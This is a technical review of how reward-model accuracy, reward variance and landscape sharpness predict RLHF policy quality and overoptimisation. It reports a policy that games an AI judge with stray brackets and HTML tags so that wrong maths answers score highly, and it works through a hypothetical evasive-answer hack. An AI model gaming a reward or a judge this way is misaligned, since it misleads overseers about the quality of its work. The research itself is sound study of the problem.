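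Huang and colleagues found that greedy search came close to the best variant on smooth landscapes but did much worse on rugged ones. Reciprocal sign epistasis, a source of ruggedness, also worsened the results of methods that used a learned proxy, though less so when they started from a pretrained model's predictions or updated the proxy after new measurements. The paper does not report how accurate the proxies were in this experiment, so we cannot tell whether ruggedness led to worse designs by increasing proxy error or by trapping the search at local optima. The researchers also looked for trends across all 20 landscapes and did not forecast results on new ones.

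Nobody seems to have measured ruggedness, the error or sharpness of a trained proxy, and the true quality of the resulting designs on the same set of problems. Combining results from separate studies is not enough. If ruggedness has a correlation of a with proxy error, and proxy error has a correlation of b with bad designs, then the correlation between ruggedness and bad designs can lie anywhere in the range

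$$ab\pm\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

If a and b are both 0.6, that range runs from −0.28 to 1. So ruggedness might not predict bad designs at all, even if both links are fairly strong.

A forecast would nevertheless be useful. The review *Opportunities and Challenges for Machine Learning-Assisted Enzyme Engineering* describes a protein landscape with strong epistasis on which model-guided evolution beat a greedy search. It adds that engineers still need a way to assess epistasis to predict when a model will be worth using.

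Towers, James and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence-free landscape inference for directed evolution*, offer a partial solution called SLIDE. It estimates ruggedness from the mutation rate and the measured traits of a mutating population, without sequence data, and uses the estimate to choose a selection strategy. NK landscapes show why this is possible in principle. If a population's average fitness is 1 unit above the landscape's average and every member then gains one random mutation, the expected advantage that remains equals the landscape's one-step autocorrelation, which might be 0.95 on a smooth landscape and 0.5 on a more rugged one. SLIDE could therefore provide an early estimate of the true objective's ruggedness, but it does not measure the error of a learned proxy.

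## Reward-model accuracy and reward variance as predictors of policy quality

In language-model experiments, the gold reward is often a large reward model, so researchers can measure it far more easily than protein engineers can test a design. They train smaller reward models to imitate it and optimise a policy against each one. They can then check which properties of a reward model, measured before the policy is trained, predict how good the policy will be.

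### The standard experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold reward model with six billion parameters to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways: reinforcement learning with PPO, and best-of-n sampling, which keeps the response with the highest proxy reward out of n.

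To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. For best-of-n this is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

with separate values of α and β for each method. A larger α means that gold reward rises faster at first, and a larger β means that it turns down sooner. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to the proxy's failures on responses unlike its training data.

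The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak gain is 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. Halving β would double the peak gain but move the peak to a KL divergence of 25, which would take about 200 billion responses per prompt. That is too many to sample in practice, so nobody would see the gold reward fall after the peak.

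Larger proxies had a smaller β with both methods. Their α changed smoothly with size for best-of-n and stayed nearly constant for reinforcement learning. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Beyond that, more data led to higher gold reward and less overoptimisation, but α and β followed less clear trends than they did for proxy size. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

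Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then matched new results up to n = 60,000. However, they were extrapolating a curve whose beginning they had already measured with the gold reward. The curves are also averages over many prompts, and a single prompt may not follow them. For one riddle, the proxy reward never fell as n increased, while the gold reward went from −0.52 at n = 1 to 0.48 at n = 10, −0.34 at n = 100 and 0.55 at n = 30,000.

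### Later versions of the curves

These experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now several generations old, but researchers still use the same design. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning to methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold measure, the formula fitted the data with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the results are not evidence for that formula in particular.

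Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took up the unclear effect of data. In their theoretical model, the gold rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. After M comparisons, a policy with a KL divergence of at most K can gain no more than

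$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

With p = 1, this limit stops rising at a KL divergence of 7.6 for 1,000 comparisons and 13.3 for 300,000. A developer with less preference data should therefore stop optimising earlier.

The test of how peak gain depends on data used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy with best-of-n, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The results clearly show that additional comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns. They are weaker evidence for the square root, although it had a statistically significant advantage over ln M for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise.

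The experiment always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so the larger datasets also contained more prompts, and the gains may come partly from that variety. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold reward to find each peak, which a developer could not do in practice. They did not train any policies, and used only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates reinforcement learning. Their theory shows that an ideal proxy can come close to the limit. It does not explain why gold reward falls, because the average reward from such a proxy always equals the average gold reward, so optimising it does no harm.

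### Accuracy as the baseline

The reward model's accuracy is the obvious predictor of policy quality. Accuracy is the share of response pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the gold reward or human judges. Benchmarks already report it, and measuring it doesn't require training a policy, so a landscape measure is useful only if it improves on predictions made from accuracy alone.

Accuracy is a strong predictor of how well a reward model works for best-of-n. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models, mostly on whether they gave the highest reward to the one correct response out of four. They also used each model to choose the best of 16 responses on seven other tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The models' average scores on the two kinds of test had a correlation of 0.87. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025) reports a correlation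 of 0.981 between accuracy and performance when reward models guide a search through an agent's possible actions. That figure comes from only five reward models, so the true correlation could be as low as 0.73 (at 95% confidence).

Accuracy was a much weaker predictor of PPO results. Malik and colleagues trained one starting policy with 17 reward models. Reward models with low accuracy tended to produce poor policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies. Some of the most accurate reward models led to much worse policies. This happened when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO.

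These results may also understate the differences between reward models. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from several PPO settings, so a policy that improved and then got much worse would still score well. The study therefore shows how well accuracy predicts the best result a developer could find by testing many checkpoints, but it doesn't show whether accuracy predicts overoptimisation.

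Accuracy failed to predict overoptimisation in *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compared two reward models that write an explanation before choosing between responses. The models' accuracies differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. Lai, Huang and colleagues trained the same eight-billion-parameter policy with each model. The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on other tests while the other's performance collapsed.

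Lai and colleagues suggest that the second reward model often chose the right response for the wrong reason, such as its use of bullet points. They used Gemini 3 Pro to compare the reward models' explanations with reference explanations. On one benchmark, 59% of the second model's correct choices had explanations that did not match the reference, compared with 40% for the first. They report that the share of choices that were correct and had a matching explanation predicts policy quality better than accuracy does. The two reward models also differed in size and training, so comparing them cannot by itself show that the explanations caused the difference in policy quality.

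*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. It reports that its benchmark, which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, correlates significantly better than other benchmarks with results from both best-of-n and PPO. The gap may therefore arise partly because developers measure accuracy on unsuitable examples.

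Even on the right examples, accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks responses correctly. A reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the rewards. But policy gradient methods also use the size of the differences between rewards.

### Why low reward variance slows training

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, which measures how much the proxy reward varies across a policy's responses to the same prompt. It equals half the average squared difference in reward between two responses drawn at random from the policy. Reward variance therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

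The connection with the return landscape is easiest to see for a simple policy that has one adjustable parameter $\theta_y$ for each response y and turns these parameters into probabilities π(y) with the usual softmax formula. If r(y) is the reward and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward, the slope of the expected return J is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-\bar r\bigr)$$

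The sum of the squares of these slopes is no larger than the reward variance. So if all the likely responses have almost the same reward, the landscape around the policy is almost flat, whether or not the reward model ranks them correctly.

Razin and colleagues prove a related result for language models in general. If V is the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least

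$$t\ \ge\ \frac{C}{V^{1/3}}$$

where C depends on the size of the increase, the penalty on KL divergence, the maximum response length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 thus makes the minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to gold reward as well as proxy reward, because both can change only as fast as the policy does.

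When reward variance is low, the objective starts out flat, and the proof shows that its higher derivatives are small too, so the slope cannot quickly become steeper. Assuming exact gradients and very small steps, low variance therefore guarantees slow progress, but high variance does not guarantee that progress will be fast.

### Two reward models compared

Suppose the simple policy is equally likely to produce each of three responses to a prompt, A, B and C. One of two reward models ranks all three correctly, while the other gets the order of A and B wrong.

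| Response | Gold reward | Accurate proxy | Less accurate proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |

The accurate proxy has a reward variance of 0.0017, and the other proxy has 0.17. The accurate proxy's rewards could still range from 0 to 1 if it gave 0 to gibberish and 1 to excellent answers that this policy almost never writes.

When training follows the gradient of the proxy, gold reward initially rises at a rate of

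$$\tfrac13\,\rho\,s_R\,s_G$$

where $s_R$ and $s_G$ are the standard deviations of the proxy and gold rewards and ρ is the correlation between them. For the accurate proxy, ρ is 1 and the rate is 0.0056. For the less accurate one, ρ is only 0.5, but $s_R$ is ten times larger, so the rate is 0.028. Gold reward therefore rises five times as fast with the proxy that makes a mistake.

Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this result. For any starting policy of this simple kind, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes progress arbitrarily slow. There is also a reward model that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly but leads to fast progress, because it gives one good response a much higher reward than the others.

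### The evidence for reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model, as the gold reward and the language model Pythia-2.8B as the policy. They trained five proxies on UltraFeedback, a standard collection of prompts and responses. For each proxy, they replaced a different share of the response pairs with "on-policy" pairs that Pythia had generated. They made a sixth proxy by shrinking the differences between gold rewards while keeping their order. They rescaled all the rewards to make their variances comparable.

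| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward with smaller differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
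| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained Pythia three times with each reward model, using RLOO, a policy gradient method. After one pass through the prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in proxy reward and 0.83 with the increase in gold reward. Accuracy on Pythia's own responses had a correlation of −0.28 with the increase in gold reward. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the increase in gold reward, at 0.94. This may be because the initial gain in gold reward depends on both the spread of the proxy rewards and their correlation with the gold reward, as in the formula from the three-response example.

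The version of the gold reward with smaller differences led to much slower progress than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of passes, training with a proxy raised gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. Razin and colleagues found similar patterns with a smaller policy, another gold reward and another dataset for preparing the policy.

Researchers can measure reward variance before training, using only the policy's responses and the proxy, so it could be used to forecast the outcome. But the evidence that it predicts better than accuracy is weaker than the correlations suggest. Judging by the published rank correlations, they rest on six reward models. With a sample of six, a correlation of 0.83 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.98. Razin and colleagues did not use the relationship to forecast results for new reward models.

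The choice of reward models is also a problem. Among the five trained proxies, variance and accuracy on Pythia's responses are almost perfectly correlated (0.999 in the table), so one cannot tell from those five which of the two matters. The negative correlation for accuracy depends on the sixth reward model, which the researchers designed to be accurate and have low variance. The result for that model confirms that such a reward model leads to slow training, as the theory predicts, but it does not show that ordinary reward models often have this problem.

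A second experiment used four publicly available reward models and several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama families. The best reward model differed from policy to policy, which supports measuring reward models together with the policy they will train. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in proxy reward, but not in gold reward, because it was inaccurate. The most accurate reward model was not always the best either.

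### When the algorithm rescales rewards

Razin and colleagues tried multiplying all the rewards by a constant to raise their variance, but in preliminary experiments this did not change the trends. With exact gradients, multiplying the accurate proxy's rewards by ten in the three-response example would give it the same variance as the other proxy and make gold reward rise twice as fast. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a few responses, and multiplying the rewards also multiplies the noise in that estimate.

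For each prompt, GRPO rescales the rewards of a group of responses by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation of its rewards. *GOPO* (2026) shows that the average squared value of the rescaled rewards is always 1, whatever the size of the original differences. In the three-response example, with large enough groups, this removes $s_R$ from the formula, so the accurate proxy would raise gold reward twice as fast as the other. The ranking of the two reward models therefore depends on the training algorithm.

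*MMR1* (2025) argues that higher reward variance on a prompt guarantees a larger expected improvement under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation only changes the constants in the bound. But those constants then differ between prompts, as the standard deviation does, so the argument does not show that larger reward differences help. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) notes that Razin and colleagues found slower training at lower variance with GRPO too. But those experiments used public reward models, which differ in many ways besides variance.

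Variance can still matter under GRPO when it reflects how often the policy succeeds. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the reward variance is 0.25 for a policy that succeeds half the time and 0.0099 for one that succeeds 1% of the time. When the choice is between one right and one wrong answer, the slope is 25 times steeper for the first policy without GRPO's rescaling and still five times steeper with it.

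No rescaling helps if every response in a group gets the same reward. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that GRPO then gets no signal from the reward. With a 1% success rate and eight responses per group, this happens in about 92% of groups. The share of prompts whose responses get different rewards is therefore a useful early check on whether training can make progress.

Researchers have also built on the theory by trying to increase reward variance. *MMR1* favours training prompts with varied rewards, and *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* adjusts the rewards to speed up GRPO. If these methods work, that supports the idea that variance affects training speed, but it does not show how well variance predicts the results of unmodified reward models.

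### Variance does not forecast a later fall

Reward variance does not show whether the proxy is right. If we reverse the less accurate proxy in the example, so that A earns 0.5, B 1 and C 0, the variance is still 0.17, but gold reward falls from the first update. Random errors in a reward model also raise its variance without giving the policy anything useful to learn.

Responses that later cause overoptimisation can also have almost no effect on the variance at the start. Suppose the policy has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a fourth response, D, with a proxy reward of 2 and a gold reward of −1. D adds only about two millionths to the less accurate proxy's variance. Gold reward would still rise at first as the policy moved towards C. But if training continued long enough with exact gradients and no KL penalty, the policy would eventually produce D almost every time.

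In terms of Gao and colleagues' curves, variance helps predict how quickly training moves away from the starting policy, but not where gold reward peaks. With a high-variance proxy, gold reward may start to fall after fewer steps. Razin and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since gold reward stopped rising sooner when they trained on the proxies than when they trained on the gold reward itself, and they note that it may then fall. They studied only six passes through the prompts and calculated their correlations after the first, when a less accurate reward model can still give higher gold reward.

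Forecasting the later fall would require information about the proxy's errors on responses the policy does not yet produce, including how heavy-tailed those errors are. Another option is to watch for warning signs during training, such as the sharpness of the region the policy has reached.

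## Gradient norm and sharpness as signs of reward hacking

Policy gradient methods calculate the gradient of the expected proxy reward at every update, so developers can monitor the gradient norm (the gradient's length) with almost no extra computation. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) argues that this norm contains information about the proxy's errors. The paper studies reward hacking, in which a policy earns proxy reward by exploiting those errors. For example, a model learning mathematics might discover formatting that makes an AI judge accept wrong answers.

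They hypothesise that reward hacking often corresponds to a sharp maximum of the proxy reward, where a small change makes the reward much lower. If so, a rising gradient norm could be a sign of hacking, and training that favours flat regions could prevent it. This seems to be the most direct link anyone has proposed between the shape of the landscape and reward hacking.

### From a flat maximum to an accurate proxy

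The argument concerns how well the proxy predicts preferences between pairs of responses from the current policy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of such preferences, response a₁ beats response a₂ with probability σ(R(a₁) − R(a₂)), where R is the reward and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If the rewards are equal, this probability is 50%, and if a₁'s reward is higher by 2, it is 88%. The preference loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the proxy assigned to the winning response. The excess loss is the proxy's preference loss minus the gold reward's.

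The first step relates changes in the parameters to changes in the response. Suppose responses are points in a continuous space, and the policy adds Gaussian noise Z of a fixed size to an average response. A small change in the parameters then shifts the average response slightly. If no such change lowers the expected proxy reward much, small shifts in the average response can't lower it much either.

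The second step limits how often the policy produces a "sharp pair", meaning two responses that are at most δ apart but whose proxy rewards differ by more than K. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the proxy is smooth, so that its slope changes by at most β per unit of distance. If the slope at the average response is at most G, a sharp pair must include at least one response farther from the average than

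$$r=\frac1\beta\left(\frac K\delta-G\right)$$

The probability of a sharp pair is therefore at most 2P(‖Z‖ > r). If the maximum is flatter, G can be smaller, which makes r larger and sharp pairs rarer.

The third step assumes that the gold reward is Lipschitz, meaning that it differs by at most L times the distance between two responses. If K is greater than Lδ, every sharp pair is then a proxy error, because the gold rewards differ by at most Lδ. The preference probabilities from the two rewards differ by at least σ(K) − σ(Lδ), and a standard inequality gives

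$$\text{excess loss}\ \ge\ 2\bigl(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\bigr)^2\,P(\text{sharp pair})$$

For example, suppose responses are one-dimensional with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, and let δ = 1, K = 2, L = 0.5 and β = 1. At most 0.5% of pairs are sharp if G is 0.5, and at most 9% if G is 1. If G is 1.75, the limit exceeds 100% and gives no information. Each sharp pair has an excess loss of at least 0.13, so if 9% of pairs were sharp, the average excess loss would be at least 0.012, which is small compared with the loss of 0.69 from random guessing.

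### Gaps in the argument

Flatness puts an upper limit on the number of sharp pairs, and the number of sharp pairs puts a lower limit on the excess loss. These limits can't be combined to calculate the proxy's accuracy, because a flat maximum rules out only one kind of error and allows any number of others, while a maximum that is sharp in the parameters allows more sharp pairs without proving that any exist.

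The gradient norm also differs from sharpness, because the gradient is zero at the top of a peak however sharp the peak is. The two are related in practice because random updates keep the policy slightly away from the top. If the expected reward near a peak is h − cθ²/2, where θ is the distance from the top and c is the curvature, the gradient norm is cθ, so at the same distance a peak with ten times the curvature has ten times the gradient norm.

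Several of the assumptions fail for language models. These models choose words from a fixed list instead of adding Gaussian noise, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two responses. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring it in the model's internal representation, where responses with similar meanings should be close together. But the gold reward may not be Lipschitz under this distance. For example, "The answer is 42" and "The answer is 43" have very similar representations in many models, though only one can be right. A proxy that correctly gave them very different rewards would create a sharp pair, which would count as an error under the argument. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this problem for reasoning tasks and rely on experiments to show that the method works for language models.

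### Flatness and robustness in simulated robots

The step from parameters to actions comes from Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, who studied tasks with continuous actions and Gaussian policies. They prove that if the return stays constant for all parameter changes up to a size ℰ, it also stays constant for action changes up to a size Δ, where approximately

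$$\Delta\le\|M\|\,\mathcal{E}$$

and M is the matrix that describes how the average action responds to the parameters. This is an upper limit on Δ, while a guarantee of robustness needs a lower one. Suppose that a unit change in the parameters can move one of a robot's joints by 10 units but another by only 0.1. Flatness within a radius of 0.01 then covers shifts of 0.1 in the first joint, but only 0.001 in the second.

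Lee and Yoon trained policies with PPO and with a version that uses sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Before each update, SAM moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that reduces the return fastest. It calculates the gradient there and applies it to the original parameters. This favours regions where nearby policies also do well. In a navigation task with a narrow gap between two obstacles, the policy trained with PPO took the shortest path, close to the obstacles, while the one trained with PPO and SAM kept a safer distance.

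The table shows results on three simulated robots, with five runs per method. Sharpness is the largest curvature in any direction. The last two columns give the share of the normal return that remained when Lee and Yoon added noise to a trained policy's actions or to the rewards during training.

| Robot | Method | Sharpness | Noisy actions | Noisy rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | PPO | 15,193 | 31% | 77% |
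| Cheetah | PPO with SAM | 276 | 76% | 92% |
| Hopper | PPO | 131 | 46% | 93% |
| Hopper | PPO with SAM | 81 | 61% | 96% |
| Walker | PPO | 7,240 | 12% | 46% |
| Walker | PPO with SAM | 272 | 40% | 83% |

On each robot, the flatter policy was more robust to both kinds of noise, but sharpness did not predict robustness across robots. The ordinary PPO policy for the hopper was less than half as sharp as the SAM policy for the cheetah, yet it lost much more of its return when its actions were noisy.

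The results with noisy rewards do not show that flatness prevents reward hacking. The noise averaged zero, so it did not change which policy had the highest expected reward. The errors in a hackable proxy consistently favour the same bad responses, so averaging over more experience does not remove them.

### Signals during training

Ackermann and colleagues first looked for a connection between sharpness and the proxy reward model's preference loss while training Pythia 1B, a small language model, to summarise Reddit posts. An eight-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold reward. At each checkpoint, they estimated sharpness by perturbing the policy's parameters 32 times and recording the largest fall in expected proxy reward. They measured the loss on pairs of the policy's current responses, with the gold model choosing the winner.

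The run had several phases, each starting with a change to the KL penalty. In each phase, the gradient norm first jumped while the proxy reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, sharpness and preference loss fell together. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but it is a concurrent signal in a single run.

The same pattern could appear if the differences between proxy rewards shrank. Suppose the proxy ranks 60% of pairs correctly and its rewards for the two responses always differ by 2. The preference loss is then 0.93. If the policy's responses become more alike and the difference shrinks to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.67, although the proxy still ranks only 60% of pairs correctly. The gradient norm falls too, because the gradient is proportional to these differences. Reporting the share of pairs the proxy ranked correctly would help distinguish this explanation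 from a real improvement in accuracy.

The gradient norm also depends on how certain the policy is. As in the earlier comparison of policies with different success rates, it is much smaller when a policy almost always gives the same response, whether or not that response is the better one. Flatness can also accompany randomness. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier work that found that flat minima are characteristic of training that rewards a policy for staying random. A test of the hypothesis should therefore compare policies with similar entropy.

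A weakness of the sharpness estimate is that it is closer to an average over directions than to the worst case in the theory. In a space of a billion parameters, the slope along the steepest of 32 random directions is typically only about 1/15,000 of the maximum.

Ackermann and colleagues observed reward hacking more directly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as the judge. The judge was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without regularisation, the judge's scores rose sharply while the policy's true accuracy peaked early, then collapsed. The policy had learned to produce excessive brackets and new HTML tags, which led the judge to score wrong answers highly. The gradient norm increased as the hacking began.

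Ackermann and colleagues do not report whether the increase came early enough to serve as a warning, and did not design an alarm. A simple alarm for a rising gradient norm would have gone off at the start of every phase of the Pythia run, when training was going well. It could also go off for problems unrelated to the proxy, such as the mismatch between the programs used for training and generation in *LongCat-Next*. Ackermann and colleagues also did not use gradient norm or sharpness to forecast results for unseen reward models, so there is no evidence yet of predictive validity in the strict sense.

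Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, report a similar signal for image generation. Because images can be changed by small amounts, they could measure sharpness in the response itself, as the fall in proxy reward when they changed an image slightly in the direction that lowered the reward most. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, to maximise the score from one reward model, and used two others as substitutes for human preference. During training, the first model's sharpness correlated negatively with the scores from the other two (−0.80 and −0.67).

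These correlations are strong, but they may only reflect that both quantities drift during training. Kim and Sim also say they used a single-step estimate of sharpness because it correlated best with generalisation. Choosing a measure this way makes its correlation look stronger than it would on new data.

### Reference resets

The phases in the Pythia run came from reference resets, a method that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025. An ordinary KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point. Reference resets instead penalise distance from a more recent copy of the policy, which Ackermann and colleagues updated every 200 steps in most experiments.

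Resets might help simply because they weaken the penalty. With a penalty weight of β, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_1(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

where π₁ is the starting policy. If training reaches the ideal policy in each of k phases, the exponential factors multiply to give e^{kR(a)/β}. A single phase with a weight of β/k would lead to the same policy.

In the experiments, however, neither a lower constant penalty weight nor a schedule that reduced the weight in each phase matched resets on Pythia 1B. After 1,200 steps, resets with a weight of 0.3 gave a similar proxy reward to a constant weight of 0.06, but a much higher gold reward. On the summarisation task, resets raised the share of summaries that the gold model rated above human-written ones by 8 to 16 percentage points for three of four language models and made almost no difference for the fourth.

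This shows that the path of training matters as well as the ideal endpoint. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the improvement to flatter regions, because small random updates tend to move the policy towards them when training continues after the reward levels off. But they also suggest that resets outperform a weaker penalty by keeping the policy near the good region found in the previous phase, which could help even if that region were not especially flat.

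### Gradient regularisation

Gradient regularisation favours flat regions explicitly. Training maximises

$$J(\theta)-\gamma\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2$$

where J is the expected proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the penalty, the method calculates the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it, and calculates the gradient again. Ackermann and colleagues used the same responses for both calculations. In one experiment this increased the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

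The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 policies on GSM8K after training with an exact check of the answer or with the AI judge. Before training, accuracy was 3.0% for the smaller policy and 37.5% for the larger one.

| Source of the correctness reward | Policy parameters | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
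| Exact check | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| AI judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| AI judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the AI judge and no regularisation, the larger policy lost almost all its ability to give correct answers. Gradient regularisation prevented this and beat the KL penalty by 12 points. The difference between 1.9% with no regularisation and 67.8% with gradient regularisation is probably too large to be chance, but the comparison with the KL penalty is less certain. Each result for the larger policy comes from a single run, and the researchers did not tune the KL weight for these experiments. They tried two learning rates each for gradient regularisation and no regularisation, but apparently only one for the KL penalty. The smaller policy had three runs per method, and its 17-point advantage over the KL penalty is much larger than the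 variation between runs.

Gradient regularisation also raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points when the answer check was exact. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to the formatting rewards, which were worth up to 3 points per response, against 2 for a correct answer, and led the policy without regularisation to focus too much on formatting. Another possible explanation is that flatness keeps the policy's responses varied. *Flat-RLVR* applies SAM to language models trained with verifiable rewards, and reports that they solve more mathematics problems given 256 attempts, without losing accuracy on single attempts. Some of the benefit with the AI judge could also come from better training in general, though probably not most of it.

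Gradient regularisation also did well with a learned reward model. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, a policy with three billion parameters beat reference responses 59.2% of the time with gradient regularisation, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 49.2% with resets. For a policy half that size, the researchers repeated the process three times, including reward model training. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty every time, but resets did best with the most accurate reward model. This is consistent with gradient regularisation helping most when the reward model makes many errors, although three reward models are too few to establish a trend.

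The reasons for the improvement are still unclear. In theory, the second gradient calculation should use new responses from the shifted policy. With one run per setting, this version scored at most 53.0% on the summarisation task with Pythia 1B, while reusing the old responses scored 58.4%. If these scores are win rates from the same test as before, a tuned KL penalty did better than both with that model, at 62.2%. Gradient regularisation may therefore not be the best choice for every task, and its success may depend on details that the theory does not cover.

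Kim and Sim's experiments with images also support flattening. AlignProp, an existing fine-tuning method, raised the score from the reward model it was optimising but lowered the score from another, PickScore, from 20.55 to 20.21. With Kim and Sim's flattening method, PickScore rose to 21.53. In all eight comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5, flattening raised the scores from the optimised reward model and from both reward models not used in training. If flattening only stopped the generator from exploiting the optimised model's errors, that model's score would probably have risen less than without flattening, so at least part of the benefit seems to come from better optimisation.

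In *Improving Model-Based Reinforcement Learning by Converging to Flatter Minima*, Ramasubramanian, Freed and colleagues (2025) used SAM to find flatter minima when training a model of how an environment responds to actions, and obtained better policies from it. Like the work on surrogates in molecule design, this shows that reducing sharpness helps, but not that measured sharpness predicts which models will mislead an optimiser.

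### Flat but wrong

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy could have a flat but incorrect maximum. Gradient regularisation could then cause reward hacking, and a low gradient norm would be falsely reassuring. They did not see this in their experiments and say they know of no proxy with such a maximum.

Suppose, for example, that a judge gives a reward of 1 to correct answers to arithmetic problems and 0.9 to any long answer that avoids committing to a number. A slight change to the policy can easily alter a digit in a correct answer, but an evasive answer remains evasive. The policy can therefore settle on a sharp peak, where it answers correctly, or a flat one, where it evades. Near each peak, the reward follows the earlier formula, h − cθ²/2. Suppose also that random updates keep the policy 0.1 away from the top of either peak, and that γ is 0.1.

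| | Correct answers | Evasive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature c | 10 | 0.1 |
| Proxy reward | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Gradient norm | 1 | 0.01 |
| Proxy reward minus penalty | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Gold reward at the top of the peak | 1 | 0 |

The penalty would switch training from favouring correct answers to favouring evasive ones, and the gradient norm would fall by a factor of 100 as the policy moved to the evasive answers. Errors that favour a broad style of writing, such as polite or cautious answers, could plausibly create a flat peak like this.

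In a LessWrong discussion titled *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies*, one commenter doubts that reward hacks are usually sharp. Nothing in the model or the reward function distinguishes hacks from other ways of earning reward, the commenter argues, so there is little reason to expect them all to be sensitive to small parameter changes. The post itself describes some evidence that hacks are sharp. Evolution strategies, which optimise the average reward of many randomly perturbed copies of a model, produced far fewer hacks than reinforcement learning when the reward depended only on how short the responses were. The discussion also suggests a sensible test, which is to measure the reward around known hacks and compare it with the reward around other solutions.

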